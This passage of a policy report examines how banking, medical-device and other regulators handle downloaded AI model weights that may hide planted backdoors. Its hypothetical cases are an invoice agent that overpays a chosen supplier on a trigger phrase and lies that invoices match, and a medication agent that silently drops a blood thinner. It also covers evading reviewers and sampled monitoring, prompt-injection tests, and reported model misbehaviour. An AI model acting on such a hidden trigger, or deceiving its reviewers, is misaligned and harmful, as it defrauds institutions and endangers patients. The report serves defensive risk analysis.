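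FedRAMP's *Cryptographic Module Use* (2026) carries this approach into the program's current rules. At their strictest, these rules require providers to protect federal customer data with a validated module or an update stream of such a module. A note added in October 2026 excludes any new algorithm in an update, since nobody has validated it. Outside FedRAMP, NIST still holds that unvalidated encryption provides no protection, which leaves agencies in a difficult position when they need to install a patch.

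### The same rule for a model that changes every week

Suppose a hospital has a validated model for reconciling medication lists and fine-tunes it every week on new cases. If a certificate covered only the validated version, each week's model would start out uncertified. If validation took a year, the hospital would have made 52 newer versions by the time each certificate arrived. At NIST's current prices, government fees for 52 submissions a year would be $130,000 if each counted as a security fix, or $832,000 if each counted as a new Level 1 module. Laboratory fees would be extra.

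FedRAMP's more flexible rule would let the hospital run every weekly version as part of an update stream. If the hospital submitted the accumulated changes as a major version every six months, it would put about 26 versions into use between submissions without outside examination. An attacker who could tamper with the fine-tuning data would only have to wait until the original model was certified.

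The flexible rule makes sense for cryptography because many updates leave the tested functions unchanged, and vendors can rerun the algorithm tests on every release. Fine-tuning can change how a model handles any input, and there is no comparable test to rerun. FedRAMP also accepts the risk of unvalidated code mainly to remove known vulnerabilities. A routine weekly fine-tune usually doesn't fix a security flaw, so the hospital would take on a similar risk without that benefit.

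The hospital could instead keep the base model fixed and put each week's changes in a separate adapter. The base model's certificate would remain valid, but if it covered nothing else, the adapter would be outside the boundary, like the password program that came with the USB drives.

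## What must a bank show before it relies on a downloaded model?

Banking supervisors in the United States, the EU and the UK expect a bank to understand and control the risks of every model it uses, including models it didn't build. They don't require a certificate for model weights, whereas US agencies must buy validated cryptography. Supervisors wrote most of their expectations for products that come from a supplier, but someone who posts free weights online hasn't agreed to supply anything.

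### US guidance on model risk

From 2011 until April 2026, the main US guidance on model risk was SR 11-7, issued by the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. Model risk is the danger of losing money by relying on a model that is wrong or misused. Bank staff who validated a model had to examine its design, monitor it in use and compare its outputs with what happened.

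The same principles applied to vendor models. According to OCC (2011), a vendor should provide test results, a clear statement of the model's limitations and evidence of how it developed the model. The bank should find out what data the vendor used, and expect the vendor to keep monitoring and updating the model. A bank that couldn't see the code had to rely more on comparing the model with others and on varying the inputs to see how the outputs changed. It also needed a plan in case the vendor stopped supporting the product.

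On April 17, 2026, the two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced SR 11-7. The new text, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), excludes generative and agentic AI models because they are "novel and rapidly evolving." It therefore does not cover an agent that reads invoices with a language model, wherever the weights came from.

The replacement is also less demanding about the models it does cover. It no longer lists what a vendor should hand over. It still calls validation of vendor products important, and its sound practices include understanding a vendor model's design, data and performance, monitoring the model, and comparing its outputs with actual outcomes. A bank that customizes the model should also document and evaluate the changes. The agencies expect the replacement to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in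 assets. The OCC bulletin announcing it, *Model Risk Management* (2026), adds that banks won't face supervisory criticism for not complying. Supervisors can still act if poor management of models leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law.

The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell concludes that banks' generative AI tools remain subject to the general expectations for risk management and governance. FINOS, a foundation for open-source software in finance, notes that fair lending law, credit reporting law and New York's cybersecurity rules still apply, among other laws, but that banks no longer have a single framework for defending a model.

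In November 2026, the OCC gave its examiners a framework for generative and agentic AI, which it calls "Super Intelligence", a term taken from a recent executive order. OCC (2026) suggests classifying risk by what could go wrong rather than by how advanced the technology is, so a simple agent that can start transactions may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents. *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) lists a model's provenance, an agent's permissions and human approval among the framework's topics. Monitoring may also need to cover rare events that could cause serious harm, which would include the triggering of a backdoor. The framework creates no enforceable requirements for banks.

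State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks. In September, their umbrella group published questions, document lists and risk tiers that examiners may use, according to *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026).

### Rules about suppliers

Other rules cover the companies that a bank depends on. The main US text is guidance that the three federal agencies issued in June 2023. According to Tyche Consulting, it still governs models that banks use through a vendor. The guidance describes how a bank should investigate a supplier, negotiate a contract, monitor the supplier's work and plan for the end of the relationship. Contract terms to consider include audit rights, notice of problems, indemnity and insurance.

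The 2023 guidance covers business arrangements made "by contract or otherwise", and the agencies note that a relationship can exist without a contract or payment. An examiner could therefore argue that a bank has a third-party relationship with the developer of a model it downloaded for free. But most of the steps the guidance recommends require the developer's cooperation. Quartz (2026) reported in June that examiners were applying existing rules on models, vendors and consumer protection to AI, and that banks had to show how they would disentangle themselves from a compromised vendor.

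The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, is stricter because it is binding law. Banks, insurers and most other financial companies must keep a register of their contracts with technology suppliers. For critical or important functions, those contracts must give the bank and its supervisors rights to inspect and audit the supplier, and the bank must have an exit plan. But DORA defines a technology service as one provided on an ongoing basis. A one-time download of free weights probably doesn't qualify, and the bank has no contract to enter in the register. DORA still partly applies to the weights, because the bank must inventory, protect and test its technology.

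In the UK, the main text is SS1/23, a statement on model risk from the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and insurers. It took effect in May 2024 and applies to banks that use their own models to calculate capital requirements. These banks should confirm that vendor models meet their internal validation standards, check the vendor's data and assumptions, and validate their own use of the product. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard says SS1/23 has "enforcement bite". Breeden and Woods, two senior Bank of England officials, wrote in April 2026 that its principles are "technology-agnostic" and deliberately include factors relevant to AI. The UK therefore has no counterpart to the US exclusion.

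In May 2026 the Bank of England, the Financial Conduct Authority and the Treasury also addressed free components more directly, in a joint statement on cyberattacks that use advanced AI. RegTech Analyst's *Bank, FCA and Treasury set out AI resilience rules* reports that firms must be able to identify, monitor and manage outside software in their networks, including open-source software. A bank that counted model weights as software would at least know which ones it was running.

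### What is missing when the weights are free

Suppose a bank wants to use an adapter from a small publisher, and its validators work through the 2011 list. They find a web page with benchmark scores and a paragraph about the training data. They ask where the data came from, but the publisher doesn't have to answer. The bank has no right to inspect the publisher's computers or interview its staff. If the publisher later discovers that someone poisoned the data, it has no contractual duty to tell the bank, and may not know that the bank uses the adapter.

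Paying a cloud company to host the weights doesn't solve this, because the contract mainly covers the hosting. A supplier that builds a product on downloaded weights can sign a full contract, but may know no more about the base model than the bank does. *Think You've Eliminated Chinese AI?* (Townsend, 2026) reports that Cisco research found a model's country-of-origin label can obscure the earlier models it came from and the behavior it inherited.

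Some developers may become easier to contract with. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, new licenses for Chinese open-weight models require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. A large bank could use that negotiation to ask the developer to tell it about defects. But the developer negotiates mainly to get paid, and the bank might get only permission to use the model.

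### What the rules and supervisors say about planted behavior

SR 11-7 and its replacement cover wrong assumptions, poor data and misuse, and the validation methods they recommend are suited to finding those problems. Neither document mentions behavior that someone deliberately plants in a model, and the recommended methods are not suited to finding hidden triggers. SR 11-7 required controls to prevent unapproved changes to a model's code. A bank can do the same for weights by checking their hash, but this catches only tampering after the hash was recorded.

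DORA and SS1/23 don't mention planted behavior in models either. The EU AI Act lists model poisoning among the attacks that high-risk AI systems must withstand, but it doesn't classify approving invoices as a high-risk use. According to Morrison Foerster, the OCC's November framework includes "data and model integrity" among its cybersecurity topics, so an examiner has grounds to ask about planted behavior.

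Much of the public concern in 2026 has been about Chinese models. The House Homeland Security Committee found that these models can behave differently in ways that ordinary evaluations may not detect. *Fears grow over companies’ use of cheaper, potentially dangerous Chinese AI* (Hodge, 2026) reports that regulators worry about companies unknowingly taking on significant risk, including through open-source software that relies on Chinese AI.

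*Chinese AI Model Writes More Hackable Code* (Arghire, 2026) reports that Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder wrote more vulnerable code for a US organization than for a Chinese one. When the task was an application for a US defense contractor, the code was 19% more likely to be hackable. This doesn't prove that anyone planted the difference, because a model can also pick up such associations from its training data. But a bank's validators would miss it if their test prompts never named the customer. To check for it, they could run each test task twice, once with the bank's name in the prompt and once with another company's.

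Breeden and Woods list the growing use of third-party models and data among the concerns that UK firms have raised with supervisors. QA Financial reports that firms doubt their current approach to model risk can keep up as AI and autonomous systems spread. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, Crosman (2026) wrote in *OpenAI models' Hugging Face breach is a red flag for bankers* that the intrusion hadn't directly affected the financial industry but was a warning to banks deploying agents.

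### The invoice agent, assuming the worst

Suppose the weights of a bank's invoice agent contain a behavior that favors one payee. The agent approves the full amount of any invoice with a certain phrase in its footer, and it pays from an account that holds $10 million. The payee is an approved supplier to whom the bank normally owes $20,000 a month, and staff compare spending with budgets every three months. These amounts, and those in the table, are illustrative.

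| Controls in place (each row adds one) | What the agent can still do | Most it can lose in three months |
|---|---|---|
| None | Pay any account any amount | $10 million |
| Payee list outside the model | Pay an approved supplier any amount | $10 million |
| Payment limits, with a person's approval above them | Overpay the supplier in small amounts | $90,000 |
| Separate check against the order and delivery record | Overpay within the permitted difference | $1,200 |

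For the payee list to work, the agent should submit only a supplier's identity and an amount. The payment system then looks up the account number in a database that the agent can't change. This stops a thief who isn't a supplier. If a supplier arranged the backdoor, the list doesn't reduce the possible loss, although the bank will know whom to sue. A person should also confirm any change of account number by calling a phone number already on file.

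In the example, the agent can approve up to $10,000 per invoice and $50,000 per supplier each month. A person must approve anything above either limit. Without the monthly limit, the supplier could split a large claim into dozens of invoices for $9,900. The monthly limit means the supplier can collect at most $30,000 a month beyond the $20,000 it is owed, or $90,000 in three months.

That figure assumes that the person approving payments rejects inflated claims. To do so, they must compare the invoice with the purchase order directly, because the agent might falsely report that the two match. Someone who reads only the agent's summary could approve a payment of any size. A second AI agent built on the same base model would be a poor approver because it could have the same backdoor.

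The last row depends on separation of duties. One employee orders the goods and another confirms that they arrived. Conventional software then compares both records with the invoice and rejects differences above 2%. Since the agent can't create orders or delivery records, the supplier can add at most 2% to the $60,000 it bills in three months, or $400 a month. An overpayment that small could go unnoticed for years, but it would hardly justify the effort of planting a backdoor.

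The check protects the bank less when the agent has authority to settle mismatches, and the bank will be tempted to give it that authority because mismatches take up much of the staff's time. The check also works poorly for services, because a manager who confirms a consultant's hours is often estimating, whereas someone can count delivered chairs.

Blocking outbound connections helps prevent theft of data, but not of money. The agents that Pallakonda and colleagues built sent credentials to an outside address. That transfer would fail if the bank's network let the agent reach only the invoice store and the payment system. Some information could still leave through permitted channels, such as the reference text on a payment. The bank can have conventional software write that text instead.

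Even with all these controls, the agent could still pay the favored supplier early, delay a competitor's invoices until the competitor stopped delivering, or overlook a refund owed to the bank. If several suppliers were involved, the losses would add up.

Banks developed most of these controls to protect themselves from dishonest employees, and the controls work even if no one knows whether the weights are clean. The bank can also test them without finding a backdoor's trigger, by temporarily replacing the agent with a program that requests the most harmful payments possible and seeing which ones go through. The results would give an examiner better evidence of how much the bank could lose than a clean scan of the weights would, because current detectors miss some backdoors.

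This approach works less well where the bank relies on the agent's judgment and has no independent record to check it against. An agent that screens transfers for fraud could let through those with a certain phrase in the reference field. The bank could limit the size of transfers that the agent clears alone and have people review a random sample, but it might learn of any fraud it missed only when customers complained.

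### What validation staff can document

Free weights give validators less information about the developer than a purchased model would, but often more access to the model itself.

| Subject | Downloaded weights | Model from a supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Hash of every file the bank runs | Version name, or hashes if the supplier provides the files |
| Origin | The publisher's public description | A written statement that the contract can make binding |
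| Training data | Whatever the publisher has released | Answers to the bank's questions, possibly incomplete |
| Testing | The bank's own tests, including scans of the weights | The supplier's results and the bank's tests; scans only with access to the weights |
| Changes | None unless the bank makes them | A hosted model may change, with notice if the contract requires it |
| Defects found later | Public reports that the bank must look for | Notice from the supplier, if the contract requires it |
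| Withdrawal | The bank can keep running its copy | The bank needs a replacement |

The supplier's file is probably more useful for finding ordinary errors, because it includes test results and someone can explain them. Its advantage is smaller for planted behavior, because a supplier that planted a backdoor would lie about it, and one that unknowingly used a backdoored base model would report that it knew of no problem. Validators with the weights can at least run Microsoft's scanner or compare a fine-tuned model with its base.

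A bank that buys a product built on open weights could have both kinds of evidence, but only with a contract that requires the supplier to name the base model, provide the files with their hashes, allow scans and report defects. Validators would still have to record that neither the supplier's statement nor the scans rule out planted behavior.

### Indemnity and insurance

A bank that uses free weights will probably have to bear any financial loss from a backdoor itself, because common open licenses provide the files "as is" and disclaim liability. Apache 2.0, under which Alibaba has released many Qwen models, lets a company that redistributes the files sell a warranty or indemnity, but the redistributor alone is responsible for honoring it.

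A paid supplier can promise compensation, but the bank has to read the terms. The indemnities that large AI companies advertise mainly cover copyright claims, and wouldn't cover money sent to the wrong account. Suppliers also often limit their total liability to about a year's fees. If a bank paid $200,000 a year for its agent and lost $10 million, such a limit would leave it at least $9.8 million short. (These amounts are illustrative too.)

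Insurance may not fill the gap. A report by the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re and MIT, cited in American Banker, found that standard policies leave significant gaps in coverage for generative AI. It also found that the number of US lawsuits related to generative AI grew by 978% between 2021 and 2025, although there must have been few such cases in 2021.

A bank's crime insurance typically covers theft by employees and by intruders who break into its computers. A payment that the bank's own AI agent requests using valid credentials, while running on weights the bank installed, doesn't fit clearly into either category. Before relying on the policy, the bank would need its insurer to confirm in writing that it covers such payments.

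## What must a hospital or device maker show before it relies on a downloaded model?

Banking supervisors expect a bank to control the risks of every model it uses, but in US healthcare the requirements depend on what the software does. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates makers of medical devices and reviews most higher-risk devices before they go on sale. Other software reaches hospitals without that review, so each hospital has to decide what evidence is enough. This distinction applies whether a company trained its own model or downloaded one.

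### Where FDA draws the line

In 2016 Congress removed some software from the legal definition of a medical device. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency applies that exemption to software that helps with clinical decisions. The software must meet four conditions:

- It doesn't analyze medical images or signals such as heart tracings.
- It works from medical information, such as test results, discharge summaries or clinical guidelines.
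- It supports a health professional's judgment without replacing or directing it.
- It lets the professional check the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't rely mainly on the software.

FDA revised its guidance on clinical decision support software twice in January 2026. It issued the first revision without seeking public comment, according to Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*. The new version is more lenient about software that gives only one recommendation. If only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions, FDA doesn't intend to enforce its device rules. The agency also deleted a line about time-critical decisions, but Hardian Health's *The FDA’s 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update* notes that several examples in the guidance still treat software for urgent decisions as a device.

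| Agent built on open weights | Likely status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts a discharge summary for a doctor to edit | Not a device | It summarizes records for a professional |
| Drafts a combined medication list for a pharmacist to check | Probably not a device | The pharmacist can compare it with the records |
| Changes medication orders without review | Probably a device | It replaces a professional's judgment |
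| Predicts a heart attack within 24 hours | Device | A doctor has too little time to check the basis |
| Tells patients how to adjust their insulin | Device | Its users are not health professionals |

An agent that writes the medication list may not be exempt from FDA device regulation. FDA's examples of exempt functions include drug interaction warnings and notices that prevent duplicate prescriptions, but writing the whole list goes beyond these. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that FDA's August 2026 discussion paper didn't settle which functions are devices. According to Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026), agents for clinical documentation and care coordination may fall outside FDA's authority, while one that takes clinically significant action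 may fall inside it.

The exemption relies on review by a professional, who could easily miss a planted omission. A pharmacist who doubts a recommended drug can check the agent's reasons against the patient's record, but if the agent leaves a drug out, the pharmacist has no recommendation to check. An agent could therefore qualify for the exemption and still make the kind of error that its reviewers are least likely to notice.

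### How a device maker accounts for somebody else's model

Suppose a company fine-tunes a downloaded model to advise patients on insulin doses. The product would be a medical device, so the company would have to account for a component it didn't develop. Device makers have long done this for operating systems and databases.

IEC 62304, the main international standard for developing medical device software, uses the term SOUP (software of unknown provenance) for generally available software that was not developed for use in a medical device, and for older software that lacks adequate development records. Downloaded weights fit the first description and often the second.

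The device maker must identify the component's name, manufacturer and exact version, and specify what it has to do and what it needs to run. Both tasks are manageable for model weights, and a hash identifies the exact version. The maker must also check published lists of the component's known faults. This works for an operating system whose developer publishes its bugs, but a model's publisher won't list a backdoor that it planted or doesn't know about.

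As amended in 2015, the standard also sorts software into three classes by the worst injury it could contribute to. The maker has to assume the software will fail, and can count only protections outside it, such as hardware, independent software or a clinical procedure. An insulin adviser that could cause a fatal overdose would belong in the strictest class unless outside protections reduced the risk. This approach suits backdoors because the maker doesn't have to estimate how likely one is.

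FDA's guidance on off-the-shelf software is harder to satisfy with free weights. For high-risk devices, the agency expects evidence that the component's developer used sound methods, and it recommends auditing the developer. FDA warns that the component may be unsuitable if an audit is impossible and the risk remains high despite other protections. The publisher of a free model has no duty to admit auditors, so the device maker would have to reduce the risk in other ways. For example, conventional software could reject any insulin dose above a limit set by the patient's doctor.

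In December 2025 FDA cleared UpDoc, a product that confines its language model in a similar way. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) describes it as conversation on the outside and a deterministic protocol (fixed rules) on the inside. MedTech Dive reported in September 2026 that no device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way, so such products are rare, if any are on sale. A backdoor in such a product's language model couldn't change the fixed rules, but it could make the model pass them a false blood sugar reading or tell the patient the wrong dose, unless conventional software also handled those numbers.

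Since 2023, US law has required makers of devices that can connect to the internet to give FDA a software bill of materials that includes open-source components. Makers also need a plan for finding and fixing vulnerabilities after sale. The law doesn't mention model weights. A programmer can often fix a faulty library by changing a few lines, but if a researcher exposed a backdoor in a model's weights, the maker would probably have to retrain or replace the model and repeat its tests, even if it had listed the weights in the bill of materials.

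### Updates that FDA approves in advance

A maker that wants to keep retraining its model can ask FDA to authorize a predetermined change control plan, which describes the future changes, how the maker will test them and what risks they could create. Once FDA authorizes the plan, the maker can release those updates without a new submission. FDA issued its current guidance on these plans on August 18, 2025, as Yoo reports in *FDA Final Guidance on PCCP* (2025). Ballard Spahr (2025) stresses that makers must carry out the changes exactly as planned.

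These plans avoid much of the delay that FIPS 140 would impose on a model that changes every week. The insulin company's plan could allow monthly fine-tuning on new glucose records, with fixed tests and pass marks. It could not easily cover a switch to a new base model, because the company wouldn't know in advance how the new model would behave. An attacker who poisoned the glucose records could get a backdoor into an authorized update, since the model could still pass every planned test.

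### What FDA says about poisoned and third-party models

FDA has addressed planted behavior more directly than the banking agencies have in their model risk guidance. FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), a January draft, lists data poisoning as a threat to medical devices. It also warns that attackers could "embed backdoors during training to later trigger biased behaviors", or amplify a pre-trained model's biases by fine-tuning it on skewed data. Taylor reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (2026) that FDA has made finalizing the draft a priority for the fiscal year that began in October 2026.

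The tests in the draft are much too weak for the threat it warns about. FDA recommends, at a minimum, fuzz testing, which feeds the software malformed inputs, and penetration testing, in which testers try to break in. Neither is likely to find a trigger made up of an ordinary drug name and a date.

To counter data poisoning, the draft suggests cleaning and authenticating data, checking hashes, looking for anomalies and adversarial training. A maker can check its own fine-tuning data this way, but it usually doesn't have the base model's training data. Adversarial training could also make backdoors harder to detect, as it did for some of the models in Hubinger and colleagues' experiment.

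FDA reviewers may ask for more than the draft suggests. Hogan Lovells' *FDA's Evolving Cybersecurity Expectations for AI/ML submissions* reports a dramatic increase in questions about AI security, including data poisoning, even for products that don't connect to the internet.

The August 2026 discussion paper deals more fully with products built on other companies' models. FDA's page about it, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, states that the paper is neither draft nor final guidance. *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) quotes FDA's concern that "the range of possible inputs and outputs may be too large" for traditional testing. The agency is considering an approach modeled on how medicine assesses doctors, in which a maker would first test the finished device on benchmarks and then confirm its performance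 in realistic clinical conditions.

Innolitics lists ten areas that the benchmarks could cover, including dosing calculations, drug interactions, resistance to hostile prompts, and human checkpoints before an agent does something irreversible. None is specifically about behavior planted in the weights. A backdoored model could do well in all ten, much as the poisoned models of Pallakonda and colleagues did on standard benchmarks.

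FDA also asks whether developers of foundation models, general-purpose models that others adapt, might voluntarily send it confidential information in a "master file". The file could include the origin of the training data, known failures and a commitment to announce updates. Device makers could refer to it with the developer's permission, but according to Hall Render the file would not clear the model for any medical use.

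The paper acknowledges that developers have "limited incentive to disclose" such information. Developers that give their weights away have even less incentive. Still, an honest developer's file could give FDA's reviewers far more information about a base model than the device maker has.

The paper also asks how device makers should detect changes that a model's developer makes, a problem that downloaded weights avoid.

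FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before sale in exchange for closer monitoring afterward. Innolitics strongly favors this because monitoring can catch failures that no earlier study could predict. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, says the agency has been reluctant to do so in practice. Monitoring only a sample of outputs would give little protection against a rare trigger. If clinicians reviewed a random 1% of outputs and the trigger affected ten patients, they would have only about a 10% chance of reviewing any of those cases.

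FDA has received more than 500 comments on the paper, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. Covington expects that formal policy could be months or years away.

### What falls to the hospital

For software that isn't a device, Hall Render advises healthcare organizations to have processes for choosing vendors, testing tools locally, reviewing outputs, training users and reporting incidents. A hospital that downloads weights itself has no vendor to question, so its staff have to do much of what a device maker would do, and FDA doesn't check the results.

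From January 2025, a federal rule required developers of certified health record systems to give users 31 kinds of information about each predictive tool they supplied, including details of its training data and testing. A hospital didn't have to document an agent it built itself, but the record system had to let it record the same details. In December 2025 the federal health IT office proposed dropping the requirement, so hospitals shouldn't count on vendors to keep supplying this information unless a contract requires it.

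Hospitals can also follow voluntary guidance published in September 2025 by the Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI, a nonprofit whose members include health systems and technology companies. The guidance covers governance, data protection, risk assessment, monitoring and staff training, and the two organizations planned to add a voluntary certification. That certification would cover how a hospital manages AI, so a certified hospital could still be running backdoored weights.

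The guidance also encourages hospitals to report AI safety incidents confidentially. This may be its most useful recommendation for detecting a backdoor, because somebody might notice the pattern if ten hospitals using the same model each reported a missing blood thinner.

### A hazard analysis of the medication agent

Device makers analyze risks under ISO 14971, and a hospital can apply the same method to an agent that isn't a device. The standard defines risk as a combination of the probability of harm and its severity. For a medication agent with a planted behavior, the analysis would trace a sequence of events:

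1. The trigger appears in a patient's record.
2. The agent leaves the patient's blood thinner off the draft list.
3. A clinician approves the list.
4. The patient goes without the drug for several weeks.
5. A clot forms and causes a stroke.

The severity is clear, because a stroke can kill or permanently disable the patient. An analyst would normally estimate the probability of reaching the fourth step, then the probability that it leads to the fifth. Clinical studies can help with the second estimate. But the first depends on whether somebody planted a backdoor and when its trigger will appear, which no number of clean test lists can reveal. Even the clinical figures could be misleading, because an attacker might choose a trigger that selects patients with mechanical heart valves, who are in much greater danger than most if they stop taking blood thinners.

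When nobody can estimate a risk's probability, ISO 14971 allows the maker to list the possible consequences and judge the risk by their severity. The standard's companion guidance gives software failure and sabotage as examples of such risks. FDA's cybersecurity guidance similarly tells makers to consider how easily someone could exploit a weakness instead of predicting how often attacks will occur. For a harm as serious as a stroke, it is sensible to assume that the agent will omit the drug and to add protection outside the agent.

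The standard also ranks types of protection, with safe design first, protective measures such as alarms second, and warnings and training last. An on-screen warning that pharmacists should check the agent's work would therefore be the weakest choice.

### Which protections would catch the omission?

Hospitals already have several safeguards against medication errors, but most of them examine the drugs that are on the list.

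| Protection | Tenfold overdose | Added drug that interacts with another | Omitted blood thinner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dose limits | Usually caught | Missed if the dose is normal | Missed |
| Interaction check | Usually missed | Usually caught | Missed |
| Pharmacist reads only the agent's list | Often caught | Often caught | Easily missed |
| Pharmacist compares the list with the original records | Usually caught | Usually caught | Usually caught |
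| Conventional software keeps every recorded drug until a person removes it | Caught if the software also copies the dose | Caught if a person must approve additions | Caught if the records list the drug in a standard form |

An omission can also disable another safeguard. Suppose a patient takes the blood thinner apixaban at home, and the agent leaves it off the list. If a doctor then prescribes ibuprofen, the interaction check won't warn that the combination can cause bleeding, because apixaban isn't on the list. If the patient resumes taking apixaban at home, they will be taking both drugs without anyone having considered the risk.

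A pharmacist's review depends heavily on what the pharmacist looks at first. It is easier to notice that apixaban is missing when starting from the home medication list and pharmacy records than from a neat draft of eight plausible drugs, where nothing shows that a ninth was left out. Comparing the draft with the full records takes much longer, and the hospital probably used the agent to save that time.

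In the safer design in the last row of the table, conventional software copies every drug from the source records into the draft, and the agent can only propose changes. The agent can't silently drop the apixaban, because a person must approve any removal.

This design creates extra work because the records will contain duplicates and drugs that patients stopped taking years ago. Suppose a hospital admits 100 patients a day with eight recorded drugs each, and the agent proposes removing one drug in ten. Staff would have 80 proposed removals to review each day, and might soon start approving them without looking. The agent could also give a false but plausible reason for a removal, such as "replaced by another blood thinner".

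The hospital could concentrate its checks on drugs that are dangerous to stop suddenly, such as blood thinners, insulin and epilepsy medicines. To illustrate, if these made up a tenth of the proposed removals, a pharmacist would have only eight a day to check against the original records. A planted behavior that removed other drugs would be more likely to go undetected, though it would usually do less harm.

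The design fails if the only mention of apixaban is in a scanned letter that the agent reads, because conventional software then has no entry to copy. A person would have to read the letter or ask the patient, or the hospital could have a second model from an unrelated developer also extract the drugs. A pharmacist would look at the letter if the two models disagreed.

When staff find an omission, they should save the complete input and run the agent on it several times in a test system. They can then change details that shouldn't matter, such as the month or the name of the ward. If the agent omits the apixaban every time with the original details but includes it when one of them changes, the hospital has reason to suspect a trigger. The saved input would also give analysts the kind of triggered example that Kaneko's recovery method requires, and could help them warn other hospitals that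 use the same weights.

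## Does any public or private scheme now certify model weights?

No public or private scheme now certifies that a model's weights are free of implanted behavior. Governments test some open-weight models, European law will require assessments of certain AI products, and private auditors certify companies and agents. To judge a document that a supplier presents from any of these schemes, a bank or hospital needs to know who the examiners were, what they examined, what they concluded and whether they searched for implanted behavior.

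### US government evaluations

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, tests downloaded weights more thoroughly than any sector regulator does. Congress gave NIST $10 million for fiscal year 2026 to evaluate the capabilities and vulnerabilities of China's leading models and to estimate how far they trail American ones, according to The Star's *US lawmakers move to mandate first comprehensive review of China’s AI capabilities* (2026).

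For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI downloaded the Chinese model from Hugging Face and ran it on its own servers. It chose an 8-bit version over the original 16-bit weights because the developer appeared to serve that version to its own users. To check the setup, CAISI reproduced the developer's published scores on two benchmarks. It didn't test a 4-bit copy, which a bank might run instead.

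Most of the assessment measures capability. One benchmark uses 41 real flaws in the JavaScript engine of the Chrome browser and measures how far a model gets in turning each into a working attack. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4%, compared with 38.1% for Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and 57.2% for its Mythos Preview. To combine results from many benchmarks, CAISI uses a formula from exam testing:

p = σ(θ − δ)

Here p is the chance that a model solves a task, θ is the model's ability, δ is the task's difficulty, and σ is a function that turns the difference between ability and difficulty into a probability. When the two are equal, the model succeeds half the time. By this measure, GLM-5.2 was about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier. The formula assumes that success depends only on ability and difficulty. A trigger would break that assumption, but the score wouldn't show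 it unless one of the tasks contained the trigger.

CAISI also tested whether prompt injection through emails, calendar events and documents could hijack an agent built on GLM-5.2. None of 31 publicly known attacks succeeded. An automated system then searched for new attacks tailored to each model, and GLM-5.2 appeared to resist longer than other open-weight models but not as long as closed American ones.

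This search is the part of the assessment closest to a backdoor test, because it tries many inputs and checks whether any leads to a bad action. But it looks for injected instructions, not backdoor triggers, and it covered only one malicious task and one way of delivering the attack.

The last group of tests covered the model's refusals. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 malicious questions about hacking, but it never refused on ten tasks that required it to build an attack step by step. None of the tests checked for planted triggers. The assessment produced a report of scores, with no pass mark or certificate.

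CAISI's other evaluations have a similar focus. In July 2026 it tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 with the UK AI Security Institute and published the results four days before the latest date planned for releasing the weights. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in one of ten attempts. A government can use such tests to judge how much a model could help an attacker, but they give a bank little evidence about whether the model would act against the bank.

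Buyers can still use independent scores to check a developer's claims. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* reports that DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse in CAISI's private tests than DeepSeek's own report suggested.

CAISI has also found behavior that depends on a condition. It reported that an earlier Moonshot model, Kimi K2 Thinking, was highly censored in Chinese but relatively uncensored in English, Spanish and Arabic. CAISI could find this because language is an obvious condition to vary, but a condition such as a customer's name or a phrase in an invoice's footer is much harder to guess.

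These results may soon influence federal purchases. NIST lists an agreement for CAISI to support evaluations when agencies acquire AI through a shared government platform.

### The White House testing framework

In June 2026 an executive order set up a voluntary framework in which developers can give the government early access to their most advanced models for cybersecurity testing. It was unclear whether the framework would cover open-weight models. According to PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (2026), officials reportedly told AI companies in early August that it wouldn't apply to American open-weight models. Within days, WIRED reported that the White House planned to include such models once they were as capable as the most advanced systems.

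Outsiders have had little way to check what followed because the government has kept the framework secret. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) notes that in a public records lawsuit, the government withheld all 60 pages it had found, including a seven-page framework dated July 31. Even that document predates the reported change of plan.

A bank therefore can't look up which tests the government runs or what a model has to do to pass. The order's stated purpose is cybersecurity, so the tests probably resemble CAISI's. Testing open weights before release is useful because nobody can recall them afterward.

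### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act places its strictest ordinary requirements on "high-risk" systems. These include systems that score individuals' creditworthiness or set prices for life and health insurance, but not those that detect financial fraud. They also include medical devices that use AI and already need outside review under EU device law.

The duties fall mainly on the provider, the company that puts the system on the market or into use under its own name. A bank that builds its own credit-scoring system on downloaded weights is the provider. It has to carry out a conformity assessment, checking the system, its documentation and the bank's quality management against the Act.

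For credit scoring, the bank does the assessment itself, then signs a declaration of conformity and adds the CE mark. No outside laboratory takes part. For a medical device, a notified body (a private organization approved by a national authority to assess products) checks the AI requirements along with the ordinary device rules. In both cases the assessment covers a complete system and its intended use, and the weights are only one component. A different product built on the same weights would need its own assessment.

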